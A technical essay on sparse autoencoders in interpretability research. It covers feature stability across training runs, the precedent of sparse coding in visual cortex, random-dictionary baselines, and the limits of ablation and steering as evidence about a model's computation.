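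A feature's frequency largely determines whether it persists across runs. In the TopK SAEs of Song and colleagues, the rarest features had an average cosine similarity of 0.51 between runs, compared with 0.96 for the most common features. In the larger SAEs of Peng and colleagues, a randomly chosen persistent feature was more common than a randomly chosen non-persistent one about 80 to 92% of the time.

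The persistence of common features across runs is weak evidence about rare ones, because representing a common feature poorly adds much more to the reconstruction error than missing a rare one. Even if the atomic theory is correct, it guarantees nothing about features rarer than its threshold. The unstable latents could be real atoms that need a wider SAE, or arbitrary axes in a shared subspace. Tracking the same unstable features through wider SAEs, with k set high enough, would help to distinguish the two.

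Embedding models may also be an easier case than the hidden layers that SAEs usually describe. An embedding summarises a whole text so that other systems can compare it with similar texts. A hidden layer's activation belongs to a single token and also has to carry the information that later layers use. A hidden layer could have more features, or features that depend more strongly on one another.

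The available seed comparisons show no sharp break between GPT-2 and the Gemini model. At the same cosine threshold, GPT-2's average recurrence of 75% with 16,384 latents lies between the Gemini model's 87% with 4,096 and 54% with 32,768. But each figure compares only runs with the same number of latents. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream, the running vector that each transformer layer reads and adds to, as a natural next place to test their predictions about size, training data and hierarchy.

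## The visual cortex precedent and random dictionaries as a control

When nobody knows the true dictionary, researchers often judge a learned one by how its atoms look and how useful its codes are. Vision scientists relied on appearance in the 1990s, when sparse coding produced atoms that resembled the responses of real neurons. Later experiments compared learned dictionaries with random ones and with dictionaries from other methods, and some of these alternatives did almost as well.

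### Edge-like atoms from natural images

The primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. Many of its neurons, called simple cells, respond to roughly a weighted sum of the light in a small part of the visual field. The pattern of weights is the cell's receptive field. A typical simple cell responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle and to detail of a particular coarseness.

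Olshausen and Field (1996), in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, asked whether sparse coding alone could produce such fields. They filtered ten photographs of natural scenes to balance coarse and fine detail, then took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from them. With x now standing for a patch of pixels, they looked for 192 atoms and a code for each patch that minimised

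‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ S(zᵢ)

They tried three penalties S with similar results. One was the absolute value, which gives the L1 objective from the first section.

Training started from random atoms and used about 400,000 patches. After training, the vast majority of atoms were small edge-like patterns at different positions, angles and scales. They were on average 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about twice as long for simple cells. Their spatial-frequency bandwidth was 1.1 octaves, compared with about 1.5 for the cells. PCA had produced patterns that spread across the whole patch, and most didn't resemble the receptive field of any known cell.

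This counted as evidence for a sparse code in the cortex because the objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and contains no information about neurons. The idea that sensory neurons should represent the world with as little activity as possible also predated the experiment, so Olshausen and Field had not invented the penalty to fit the cells.

Olshausen and Field tested their algorithm on artificial images built from known sparse components, including overlapping edge-like patterns, and it recovered the components. They also compared the trained atoms with untrained, random ones as a control. Codes that used the random atoms were already fairly sparse, because the search pushes most coefficients towards zero whatever the atoms are. Kurtosis is high when most coefficients are near zero and a few are large, and training raised it from 7 to 20 at the same reconstruction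 error.

The 1996 dictionary had fewer atoms than pixels. Olshausen and Field (1997) then studied the case closer to SAEs in *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set*, where the atoms outnumber the effective dimensions of the input and overlap.

Olshausen and Field claimed in 1996 that reconstruction and sparsity are *sufficient* to account for the main spatial properties of simple cells. This does not show that a sparse code is necessary, and they noted that several similar algorithms might produce the same filters. They also listed responses their model did not explain, such as the preference of some simple cells for one direction of motion and the strongly nonlinear behaviour of cells at later stages.

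### Other routes to the same filters

Fifteen years later, Saxe, Bhand and colleagues (2011), in *Unsupervised learning models of primary cortical receptive fields and receptive field plasticity*, compared five algorithms on the same task:

- sparse coding
- a sparse autoencoder
- K-means clustering
- independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for filters whose outputs are as statistically independent as possible
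- a restricted Boltzmann machine, a two-layer probabilistic network

All five methods learned edge-like filters. These matched recordings from macaque V1 on four of the five properties tested, but not on the coarseness of detail that cells respond to most strongly. None of the methods produced the "blob" fields, with a single excitatory region, that some cells have.

The algorithms also gave similar results on a harder test, predicting the effects of changing an animal's early experience. Kittens that wore goggles restricting them to one orientation developed an excess of cells that preferred it, and every algorithm did the same when trained partly on images filtered to imitate the goggles. Saxe and colleagues found no setting in which the algorithms' results differed qualitatively. They suggest this is because all five search for a sparse description that preserves information about the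 input. The resemblance to V1 therefore favours this broad family over PCA, but does not single out sparse coding within it.

Methods that learn similar filters may still produce different codes. *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020) describes a linear autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder and an iterative form of sparse coding, all trained on a million image patches. All three learned similar oriented filters, but the sparse coding units responded more selectively to their preferred angle because they compete with one another. Some V1 cells also appear to be more selective than a single linear filter followed by a fixed nonlinear function could be. A one-pass SAE encoder has the same limit on its selectivity, even when its dictionary is good.

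The finer details of receptive field shape seemed like they might identify the right kind of sparsity. In 2002, Dario Ringach showed that real fields vary more in shape than those the early models produced. Rehn and Sommer (2006), in *A network that uses few active neurones to code visual input*, attributed this difference to the penalty. The early models limited total activity, as an L1 penalty does. Rehn and Sommer instead limited the number of active units, as TopK does, and reported that their model accurately predicts the distribution of shapes in cats and monkeys.

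Rentzeperis, Calatroni and colleagues (*Beyond ℓ1 sparse coding in V1*, 2023) weaken that argument from shape. At a fixed level of sparsity, both types of penalty gave fields similar to those in V1, and most units became less selective for orientation as the dictionary grew. The shape of a field therefore depends on the size of the dictionary as well as on the penalty. They argue for limiting the number of active units on grounds of efficiency instead. The L1 method needed ten times as many units as their best alternative to reconstruct images equally well at the same sparsity.

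### How much orientation helps

If V1 cells have oriented receptive fields because these encode images efficiently, replacing them with other filters should make the code noticeably less efficient. Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) tested this in *Natural Image Coding in V1* with small patches of colour and greyscale images.

Neighbouring pixels are highly correlated, so a pixel-by-pixel description of an image is very redundant. Many sets of filters remove these pairwise correlations. ICA finds the set that removes the most redundancy overall, and its filters are oriented. As a control, Eichhorn and colleagues picked one of these sets at random, and its filters had no regular shape.

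| | Colour | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Redundancy removed by the random filters (bits per component) | 4.07 | 3.13 |
| Additional redundancy removed by ICA | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| ICA's addition as a share of the total | 3.2% | 2.4% |

Oriented filters were also worse for compression. ICA, which produces them, needed up to one bit more per component than PCA for the same error in the reconstructed pixels.

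In a further comparison, a two-parameter statistical model that does not use the shapes of the filters fitted the images better than ICA did. The ICA coefficients were also clearly dependent on one another. This contradicts ICA's central assumption that images are sums of independent components, even though its filters look like the receptive fields of V1 cells.

The study covers only linear filters, with no more filters than pixels. Olshausen and Field's model is more general, and Eichhorn and colleagues expect that it could fit images about as well as their two-parameter model. They conclude that oriented linear filters capture little of the more complex structure in images, not that the cortex ignores it. Still, filters can closely resemble real neurons and do almost no better than random filters on the objective that was supposed to explain the resemblance.

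### Random dictionaries in image classification

Usefulness is the other common test of a dictionary. *The Importance of Encoding Versus Training with Sparse Coding and Vector Quantization* (Coates and Ng, 2011) separated the dictionary's contribution from the encoder's by combining each of several dictionaries with each of several encoders. A linear classifier then used the resulting codes to recognise objects in images.

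The table gives the classifier's accuracy in percent. In each cell, the first figure is for codes found by a sparse coding search, and the second is for codes from a one-pass encoder with a fixed soft threshold.

| Dictionary | CIFAR-10 | NORB | Caltech 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned by sparse coding | 78.5 / 78.5 | 94.1 / 93.5 | 72.6 / 67.7 |
| Random samples of the data | 76.6 / 78.1 | 95.0 / 93.6 | 72.6 / 64.3 |
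| Random noise | 74.0 / 73.2 | 93.8 / 93.1 | 67.2 / 66.6 |

When sparse coding's search was the encoder, a dictionary of randomly chosen samples came within two percentage points of the learned dictionary's accuracy on CIFAR-10, matched it on Caltech 101 and exceeded it on NORB. On the CIFAR-10 test set, random patches encoded with a soft threshold reached 79.1% accuracy, slightly above the 78.8% reached when sparse coding was used both to learn the dictionary and to encode the images.

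Samples of the data contain information about what images look like, so they are not random directions. A dictionary of pure noise was 4.5 points worse than the learned dictionary on CIFAR-10 with the search and 5.4 points worse on Caltech 101, but it was almost as good on NORB.

Coates and Ng conclude that the choice of encoder matters more than the choice of dictionary, which mainly has to cover the space of inputs so that every input has a few atoms near it. They expected learning the dictionary to matter more when it is small, because fewer atoms then have to cover the space. Their CIFAR-10 dictionaries had 1,600 atoms for patches described by 108 numbers.

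The classifier could also combine 12,800 features from each image, so no single atom had to represent anything in particular. Tests of SAEs try to avoid this problem by examining latents one at a time or in small groups.

### Frozen SAEs on Gemma

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) ran a similar control on language models in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the same shape as the Gemma-sized dictionary in the earlier example. They then trained three restricted versions on the same data with the same settings.

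- In the frozen decoder version, the atoms are random and never change, and only the encoder learns.
- In the soft-frozen decoder version, the atoms start out random and can move, but each must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.
- In the frozen encoder version, the encoder's directions are random and never change, and only the thresholds and the atoms learn.

If standard tests detect meaningful features, an ordinary SAE should clearly outperform the restricted SAEs. But the restricted SAEs did nearly as well on interpretability (0.87 vs. 0.90 for ordinary SAEs) and sparse probing (0.69 vs. 0.72), and scored slightly higher on causal editing (0.73 vs. 0.72).

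The interpretability score is how accurately a language model predicts, from a description of a latent, whether that latent activates on a text. Half the test texts activate the latent, so guessing would score 0.5. Sparse probing here uses only one latent per concept. Causal editing uses RAVEL. For example, a test might copy some latent values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and check whether the model's output now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

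No single restricted SAE achieved all three scores. The table shows results for BatchTopK SAEs with k = 160, averaged over three training runs.

| | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
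| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The frozen decoder got the probing score of 0.69 but did poorly on causal editing, while the soft-frozen decoder got the editing score of 0.73 but did worse on probing.

Korznikov and colleagues repeated the comparison at layer 19 and on Llama-3-8B. The fully trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and it was significantly better on one-latent probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. Full training therefore usually helps, and Korznikov and colleagues' word "match" is too strong for many of the results. But the gaps are often small. At layer 12, the frozen decoder achieved 87% of the fully trained SAE's one-latent probing score, counting only accuracy above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

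An edit that does nothing should score about 0.5 on causal editing, because the score averages whether the chosen attribute changed and whether the others stayed the same. One frozen-decoder SAE on Llama-3-8B failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.5. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for a fully trained SAE of the same type. At layer 19 of Gemma, every SAE scored between 0.49 and 0.52. The test barely separates SAEs in those two places, so close scores there don't show that the SAEs are equally good. At layer 12, where the test separates them better, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is barely above the score expected from an edit that does nothing.

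### How random the frozen SAEs are

The restricted SAEs can still learn a lot. Freezing the decoder leaves all 170 million encoder weights free to change, and the encoder determines when a latent fires, which is all that interpretability and probing depend on. The SAE with a frozen encoder is therefore the better control for these two tests, and it did worse. It scored 0.638 on one-latent probing, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, where the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

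Random directions still score 0.638, well above guessing. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests. A cosine of 0.8 allows an atom to turn by 37 degrees. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any atom being able to reach a given feature's direction to within this limit is below 10⁻³¹⁵, and they infer that the SAE must be combining nearly random directions. However, an atom does not have to point exactly along a feature to represent part of it. If u is the starting direction and f is a feature at right angles to it, the atom

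0.8u + 0.6f

satisfies the constraint and has a cosine of 0.6 with the feature. By a rough calculation, the best of 73,728 random directions would have a cosine of only about 0.09 with it.

Scores fell slowly as the limits on how far atoms could turn were tightened. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which lets an atom turn by at most about 18 degrees, the causal editing score was 0.681. It was 0.562 when the same kind of random atoms could not move at all. A small amount of learning therefore accounts for most of the gain from training.

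This weakens the claim that random features pass the test, but passing still doesn't show that an atom's direction is correct. A mostly random atom can contribute to a score as high as a fully trained one's. The test also learns which latents to swap and can swap many at once, so their random parts could cancel while the useful parts add up.

Ordinary training may also leave atoms close to their random starting directions for some time. After 5% of training, one JumpReLU SAE explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, even though most of its atoms were still close to where they started.

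### How much variance random atoms explain

Explained variance separates trained from random dictionaries better than the other scores do, but only if we know how much variance random atoms would explain. Suppose an SAE has 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions and keeps the 160 whose inner products with an activation are largest.

1. Each chosen atom has a cosine of about 0.066 with the activation.
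2. The squares of the 160 cosines add up to S = 0.69.
3. The rest of each atom points in an unrelated direction and acts as noise. With the best overall scaling, the reconstruction explains a share S/(1 + S) of the activation's squared length, which is 41%.

The frozen decoder with uniformly random atoms explained 43% for BatchTopK. The 57% in the table comes from random atoms drawn to match how Gemma's activations vary, so they contain some information about the data. For Llama-3-8B, the same calculation gives 30%, and the measured figures were 27% and 29%. Geometry alone accounts for almost everything these dictionaries explained. The fully trained SAEs explained 85% on Gemma and 81% on Llama, so they had clearly learned something about the activations.

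### High explained variance without the true features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested whether good reconstruction means finding the right atoms. They created synthetic activations from 3,200 random features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct number of latents and the correct k.

| SAE | True features recovered, equal frequencies | True features recovered, uneven frequencies |
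|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 7 to 9% |
| JumpReLU and Matryoshka | almost none | 7 to 9% |

With equal frequencies, the three types that failed still explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues describe this as reasonably strong, but the calculation for random atoms gives about 60% here, because 3,200 directions cover a 100-dimensional space quite densely. Comparing the three types with a random baseline would therefore have revealed the failure.

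With uneven frequencies, all four types explained about 71%, and the SAEs found almost only the most common features. The share of features recovered understates this result, because frequencies ranged from about 6% of activations to 3 in a million. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all the times a feature is active, and TopK's 43% would account for about 99%. An interpreter may still need the rare features, but missing them barely affects reconstruction.

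The test is also unusually hard. The rule of thumb from the phase-transition experiments implies that recovering codes with 20 active features out of 3,200 requires 2 × 20 × ln(160), or about 203 dimensions. The test had only 100, which by the same rule is enough for only about 8 active features. A search might therefore fail to recover many of the codes exactly, even with the true dictionary.

TopK nevertheless found nearly every atom when frequencies were equal, so learning a dictionary does not require exact codes. I estimate roughly that an encoder that kept the 20 largest inner products with the true atoms would pick only about 7 of the 20 active features. But each latent's feature would be present on about a third of the activations where the latent fires, compared with 0.6% of all activations. Over many activations, the errors can average out and leave the right direction.

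The reason BatchTopK failed is less clear, since it differs from TopK only in sharing its limit on active latents across a batch. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's stricter limit leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to find. BatchTopK did learn the true features in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiment with 50 features in 100 dimensions, so the number of features relative to dimensions or the training settings may also matter.

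The same four types gave a similar ranking on SynthSAEBench. At k = 100, the average cosine between a true feature and its closest atom was 0.83 for TopK, 0.50 for JumpReLU, 0.49 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for Matryoshka. TopK also explained the most variance and Matryoshka the least. The type with the best reconstruction therefore also had the best dictionary, unlike in the experiments with matching pursuit or with k set too low.

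On Gemma, frozen versions of TopK were again competitive with the fully trained version. Korznikov and colleagues take this to mean that TopK's success on synthetic data was an artefact of the simple setup. That doesn't follow from their other results. If good and bad dictionaries can score alike on these tests, then similar scores cannot show that TopK's dictionary for Gemma is bad.

### Choosing the right wrong dictionary

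Resemblance and benchmark scores are evidence for a dictionary only if a wrong dictionary would have scored worse. The edge-like atoms of 1996 passed this test against PCA but not against K-means. Explained variance on Gemma passes it against random atoms. Causal editing at layer 12 passes it against frozen atoms but not against soft-frozen ones. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap on each test separately. They present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs rather than of SAEs themselves.

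The soft-frozen decoder should fail on one measure, agreement between training runs. Two runs start from unrelated random directions, and each atom must stay within 37 degrees of its start. Even if the closest atom in each run turns as far as possible towards the same feature, each will have a cosine of about 0.67 with that feature, and the two atoms will have a cosine of only about 0.45 with each other. This is well below the threshold of 0.7 used in most of the seed studies. The recurring features in those studies must therefore have moved much further from their starting points.

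A random dictionary is also the easiest kind of wrong dictionary to beat. A learned dictionary can beat it and still have absorption, such as an atom that merges "dog" into "golden retriever". A test for that error needs a dictionary with such merged atoms as the control.

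## Whether the model computes with the recovered features

Even a dictionary that outperformed every control would not establish the first or last of the five premises. The first is that activations are sparse linear mixtures, which recovery theorems assume. The last is that the network computes with the features in the dictionary, which the theorems do not cover.

### Why activations might be linear mixtures

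Klindt and colleagues base their case for linear mixtures on a 2024 theorem by Patrik Reizinger and others about classifiers. Suppose latent variables generate a set of images, and a network learns to classify the images with an encoder followed by a linear classifier. If the network reaches the lowest possible loss, and the data meet certain conditions, the encoder's output is a linear function of the latent variables. This holds no matter how nonlinear the process that generated the images is.

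The theorem doesn't cover superposition, as Klindt and colleagues acknowledge. It needs as many dimensions as latent variables, and it assumes dense variables on a sphere, while sparse coding assumes sparse ones. It also concerns the layer that feeds the classifier, but researchers often train SAEs on earlier layers.

A more direct test used the image model ViT-B/16. Its representation of an elephant with a pink ball was close to the sum of its representations of each object alone. Ten more examples supported this pattern, which did not hold for raw pixels.

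Adding separate features for colour and shape is not always enough to represent a scene, though. If a model stored only "blue", "red", "triangle" and "square", a blue triangle with a red square would produce the same sum as a blue square with a red triangle. A model that distinguishes the two scenes must store something more, perhaps "blue triangle" itself. Latents for such combinations are therefore not always artefacts of the sparsity penalty.

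### Days of the week

Some features seem to need more than one number to represent them. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multi-dimensional feature as reducible if a rotation and a shift can split it into two parts that are statistically independent or that never occur together. For example, latitude and longitude might be independent, and different dog breeds might never occur together. Points on a circle can't be split in either way.

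To find irreducible features, "Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear" groups SAE atoms by cosine similarity and looks at the shape of the activations each group reconstructs. In three of the 1,000 GPT-2 groups, the activations for days, months and years lie in order around circles. These groups rank 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined measure of irreducibility.

An SAE can represent the days of the week, seven points on a circle, with seven atoms, one per day. Each day then needs only one latent, so the code is as sparse as possible. But neighbouring atoms are only 51 degrees apart, with a cosine of 0.62, and only the angles between the atoms, not the code, show that Tuesday follows Monday.

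Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circle. They asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 29. They then moved the activation at the starting day's token to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of that activation to its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

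The plane they found by grouping SAE atoms also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, moving the activation within this plane put the new answer ahead of the old one by 2.01 points in the model's raw scores, compared with 2.58 for a circle fitted directly to the activations. When they applied both layer 8 circles at layer 6, the one from the SAE still gave a lead of 2.32, while the directly fitted one had almost no effect. In this case, the SAE recovered something the model uses, but as a plane spanned by a group of latents rather than as a single latent.

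Such features may be rare. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable ones but could not tell whether their method missed others. A circle also fits a broader definition of linear representation, in which an activation is a sum of points from low-dimensional subspaces.

### Encoder geometry and concept geometry

The choice of encoder also limits which concepts a single latent can isolate. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) derive these limits from the region of activation space where each latent is active.

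| Encoder | Where a latent is active | What it assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | on one side of a flat boundary | a flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | in a set of cones | concepts differ in angle and all have the same number of dimensions |

Suppose three concepts lie along one line from the origin, at distances 1, 2 and 3. No flat boundary separates the middle one from the other two, so no ReLU latent can respond to it alone.

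Hindupur and colleagues tested this on clusters of points in two dimensions. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents identified a separable cluster with an F1 of 1, but never exceeded about 0.5 on a cluster that no flat boundary could isolate. A second experiment used five clusters in a 128-dimensional space, each with a dimension between 6 and 126. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension.

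They also designed an encoder, SpaDE, that gives each latent a location in activation space and activates the latents nearest to the input. It scored 1 on both kinds of cluster in the first experiment. On the image model DINOv2, its best latents identified four of ten image classes perfectly.

These experiments show what happens when an encoder's assumptions fail, but they don't measure how often this happens in language models. Each data point belonged to only one concept, whereas under the superposition hypothesis, several features add together. Hindupur and colleagues do not present SpaDE as the best encoder for every purpose.

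### Structure in the reconstruction error

If activations were sparse linear mixtures plus random noise, a good enough SAE would leave only noise in its reconstruction error. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) examined the errors of public SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. A linear map from the activation predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. Larger SAEs also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

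Missing features could explain much of the predictable error, which shrank as the SAEs grew. The rest, which Engels, Smith and Tegmark call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size in middle layers as SAEs got wider at a fixed k. It was also harder to decompose. A new SAE trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the predictable error. They suggest that the nonlinear error may not consist of features that a larger SAE would learn.

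The nonlinear part of the SAE's error could arise even if every activation were a sparse linear mixture, which limits what it implies about activations. The error is the activation x minus the SAE's reconstruction. Because x is a linear function of itself, the nonlinear part of the error is the nonlinear part of the reconstruction with its sign reversed, so it measures a distortion in the SAE's output.

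The encoder is probably not the main cause of this distortion. Replacing it with a pursuit algorithm reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5% but left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. At least two other explanations remain, that the dictionary has wrong atoms or that the activations are not sparse mixtures, and the experiment cannot distinguish between them.

### The same activations with a different next layer

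The last premise could fail even if the first four held exactly. Take the three-vector example with only one feature active at a time. A few activations along each atom then identify the dictionary, and every code is unique. Now suppose the next layer has a single neuron, which computes

max(0, −D₃ · x)

The inner products of −D₃ with D₁, D₂ and D₃ are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the neuron's output is ½(z₁ + z₂). The activations contain three variables, but the next layer uses only one quantity, the sum of the first two.

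A different next layer, with one neuron for each atom, would read all three features separately from the same activations. An SAE would learn the same dictionary in both cases, because its training doesn't use the next layer's weights. The conditions in the identifiability theorems, such as spark and the variety of supports, also concern only the dictionary and the codes, so we can't use a theorem with only those conditions to determine which of the two networks produced the activations.

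Two parts of one network can also split the same activation into different features. One might use a "cat" direction to retrieve facts about cats, while another uses a "furry" direction across all animals. In that case, the model uses more than one set of features.

### Months and base-10 addition

The structure of a language model's activations can suggest a computation that the model doesn't perform. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay et al., 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by adding 6 and 8 to get 14, then converting 14 to February. It does this even though language models place months around a circle, where moving six steps from August would also give the answer.

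They identified a small subspace at layer 18 that carries the answer, and copied its contents between prompts. Copying from "6+8=" into a question about months made the model answer February. This worked about as often as the model answers such questions correctly by itself. Copying in the other direction made the model complete an addition problem with the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never made it answer with a month.

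The model relies heavily on the same 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those at that layer, for tasks involving months, weekdays, hours and ordinary addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons of that kind in the layer reduced it only to 86%.

This is consistent with the circle experiments by Engels and colleagues, who changed the activation at the token for the day or month, before the addition. The model gets the starting month from the circle but uses a different representation for the addition. Feucht and colleagues studied one model with probes and neurons, so their result does not test SAE latents directly. It does show that researchers can find a clear structure, and even show that it affects the answer, without learning what algorithm the model uses.

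### SAEs on untrained transformers

One might reply that training shapes activations to suit the later layers, so the structure of the activations should reflect what those layers use. We can test this on untrained networks, which have learned no computation.

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared the trained models with versions with random weights. As a control, they gave the trained models fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, the vector that represents the token at the first layer. A language model then described 100 latents from each SAE and used the descriptions to predict where the latents were active.

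In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights were similar, while the control scored near chance. The gap between trained and random weights was wider in the smallest models.

A simple explanation is that the sparse structure comes from the text itself. If the input to a layer is Dz and the layer multiplies it by a random matrix A, the output is (AD)z, which has new atoms but the same sparse code z. A random network can therefore pass on features of the text, such as which word is present, without learning anything about them. An SAE that recovered this code would find true variables in the first sense, the factors behind the data, but not variables the model had learned to use. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser, so the data may not explain everything.

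The latents did differ in later layers, where those from trained models were active on a wider range of tokens and those from random models remained tied to one or a few. Heap and colleagues claim that high description scores do not show that SAEs find more in trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more.

A better measure would include the network's computation. In *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) train one SAE on the input to a part of the network and another on its output, then measure how strongly each output latent depends on each input latent. The training favours pairs of SAEs in which most of these dependencies are close to zero. With SAEs trained this way, the dependencies were always substantially sparser in trained transformers than in random ones. They were still somewhat sparser with ordinary SAEs, which suggests that ordinary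 latents partly align with what the network has learned to compute.

### Canonical units

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, define canonical units as unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They tested completeness and atomicity on SAEs with 768 to 98,304 latents for layer 8 of GPT-2.

To test whether a smaller SAE was complete, they added latents to it from a larger one. Latents unlike any in the smaller SAE tended to improve its reconstruction, so it was incomplete. In one SAE with 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the SAE half its size, including one that responded to the phrase "make sure".

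To test whether the atoms of a large SAE could be broken down further, they trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on all 49,152 of them. The meta-SAE described each one as a sum of about four atoms from its own set of 2,304. An "Einstein" atom, for example, was split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words beginning with E, among others. Given only descriptions of an atom's parts, a language model picked the right atom from five options 73% of the time.

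The evidence that small SAEs are incomplete is strong, but the atomic theory described earlier predicts the same result, because a small SAE would find only the most common features. The evidence against atomicity is weaker, because the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the atoms, and a shared component may reflect overlap between related features rather than a merged latent. An atom that can be divided geometrically may also still act as one variable in the model's computation. Even if "Einstein" is a sum of other directions, later layers might respond to the combination as a unit, for example to recall the year of his birth.

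### What ablation and steering show

To answer the second question, we have to change the activations and observe what the model does. Ablation, which removes a latent's contribution, and steering can both give a misleading answer, even in the small network above. Suppose the first feature has strength 3, so the neuron's output is 1.5.

| Change | New code | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 0) | 1.5 |
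| Ablate feature 1 | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| Steer with 2 units of feature 2 | (3, 2, 0) | 2.5 |
| Replace feature 1 with feature 2 | (0, 3, 0) | 1.5 |

Ablation and steering suggest that both features matter, and in a sense they do. Only the replacement shows that the neuron doesn't distinguish between them. A useful experiment therefore has to test predictions about which changes will alter the output and which won't.

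The absorption study did this for the "short" latent in Gemma. It removed the "starts with S" direction from the latent's atom and found that ablating the latent then had no significant effect.

Copying part of an activation between prompts can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warns that a copied subspace can have the intended effect on behaviour without being what the model normally uses. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation is 2 for one prompt and 0 for another, the second coordinate is always 0, and later layers read only the second. Copying the component along the diagonal direction from the first prompt to the second changes the second prompt's activation from (0, 0) to (1, 1). This changes the output, although neither coordinate normally carries the difference between the prompts to the output.

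Steering also has side effects when atoms overlap. Adding s units of one atom changes the reading along another by s times their inner product. If two atoms have an inner product of 0.5, like the golden retriever atoms in CLIP, adding 4 units of one raises the reading along the other by 2. In the small network, adding one unit of the third feature lowers the neuron's output from 1.5 to 0.5, although that feature doesn't change the output when it occurs alone.

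Better reading directions cannot remove all of these effects. The rank argument behind the amortisation gap theorem shows that when there are more features than dimensions, some linear readings must respond to other features' atoms. A nonlinear layer can filter out small disturbances, but strong steering makes them larger. In a rough calculation with 73,728 random atoms in 2,304 dimensions, adding one atom at strength 10, where 1 is normal, would push the readings of about 600 absent features above 0.5.

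Side effects therefore do not prove that a latent is wrong. The scores of soft-frozen SAEs on causal editing also showed that a successful edit is not enough to prove a latent right. It helps to compare SAEs with a known alternative, and *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) proposes comparing them on specific tasks with dictionaries built from labelled concepts relevant to the task.

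### When a useful description is enough

Many uses of SAE latents do not require the model itself to compute with them. A latent that responds to medical text can help a researcher search a dataset, even if the model never uses that latent's direction. A detector only needs to be accurate on the inputs it will be given, and a steering method can be judged by the behaviour it produces, including side effects. Leask and colleagues therefore recommend trying SAEs of several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

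Explaining a model's algorithm requires more. In *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith defines a strong feature as a direction with a specific function in the model. The strong hypothesis is that these features are enough to describe any mechanism usefully. Explanations that treat SAE latents as the parts of a mechanism depend on something close to this hypothesis. So does the longer-term aim, described by Engels and colleagues, of turning a model's circuits into formally verifiable programs.

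Guarantees about what a model will *not* do also need the stronger claim. In the small network, if every test input contained only the first feature, deleting the first latent would appear to stop the neuron from activating. But the neuron would activate again on any input that contained the second feature. Similarly, the lack of a "deception" latent doesn't show that a model has no representation of deception, because the SAE may have missed it or spread it across several latents.
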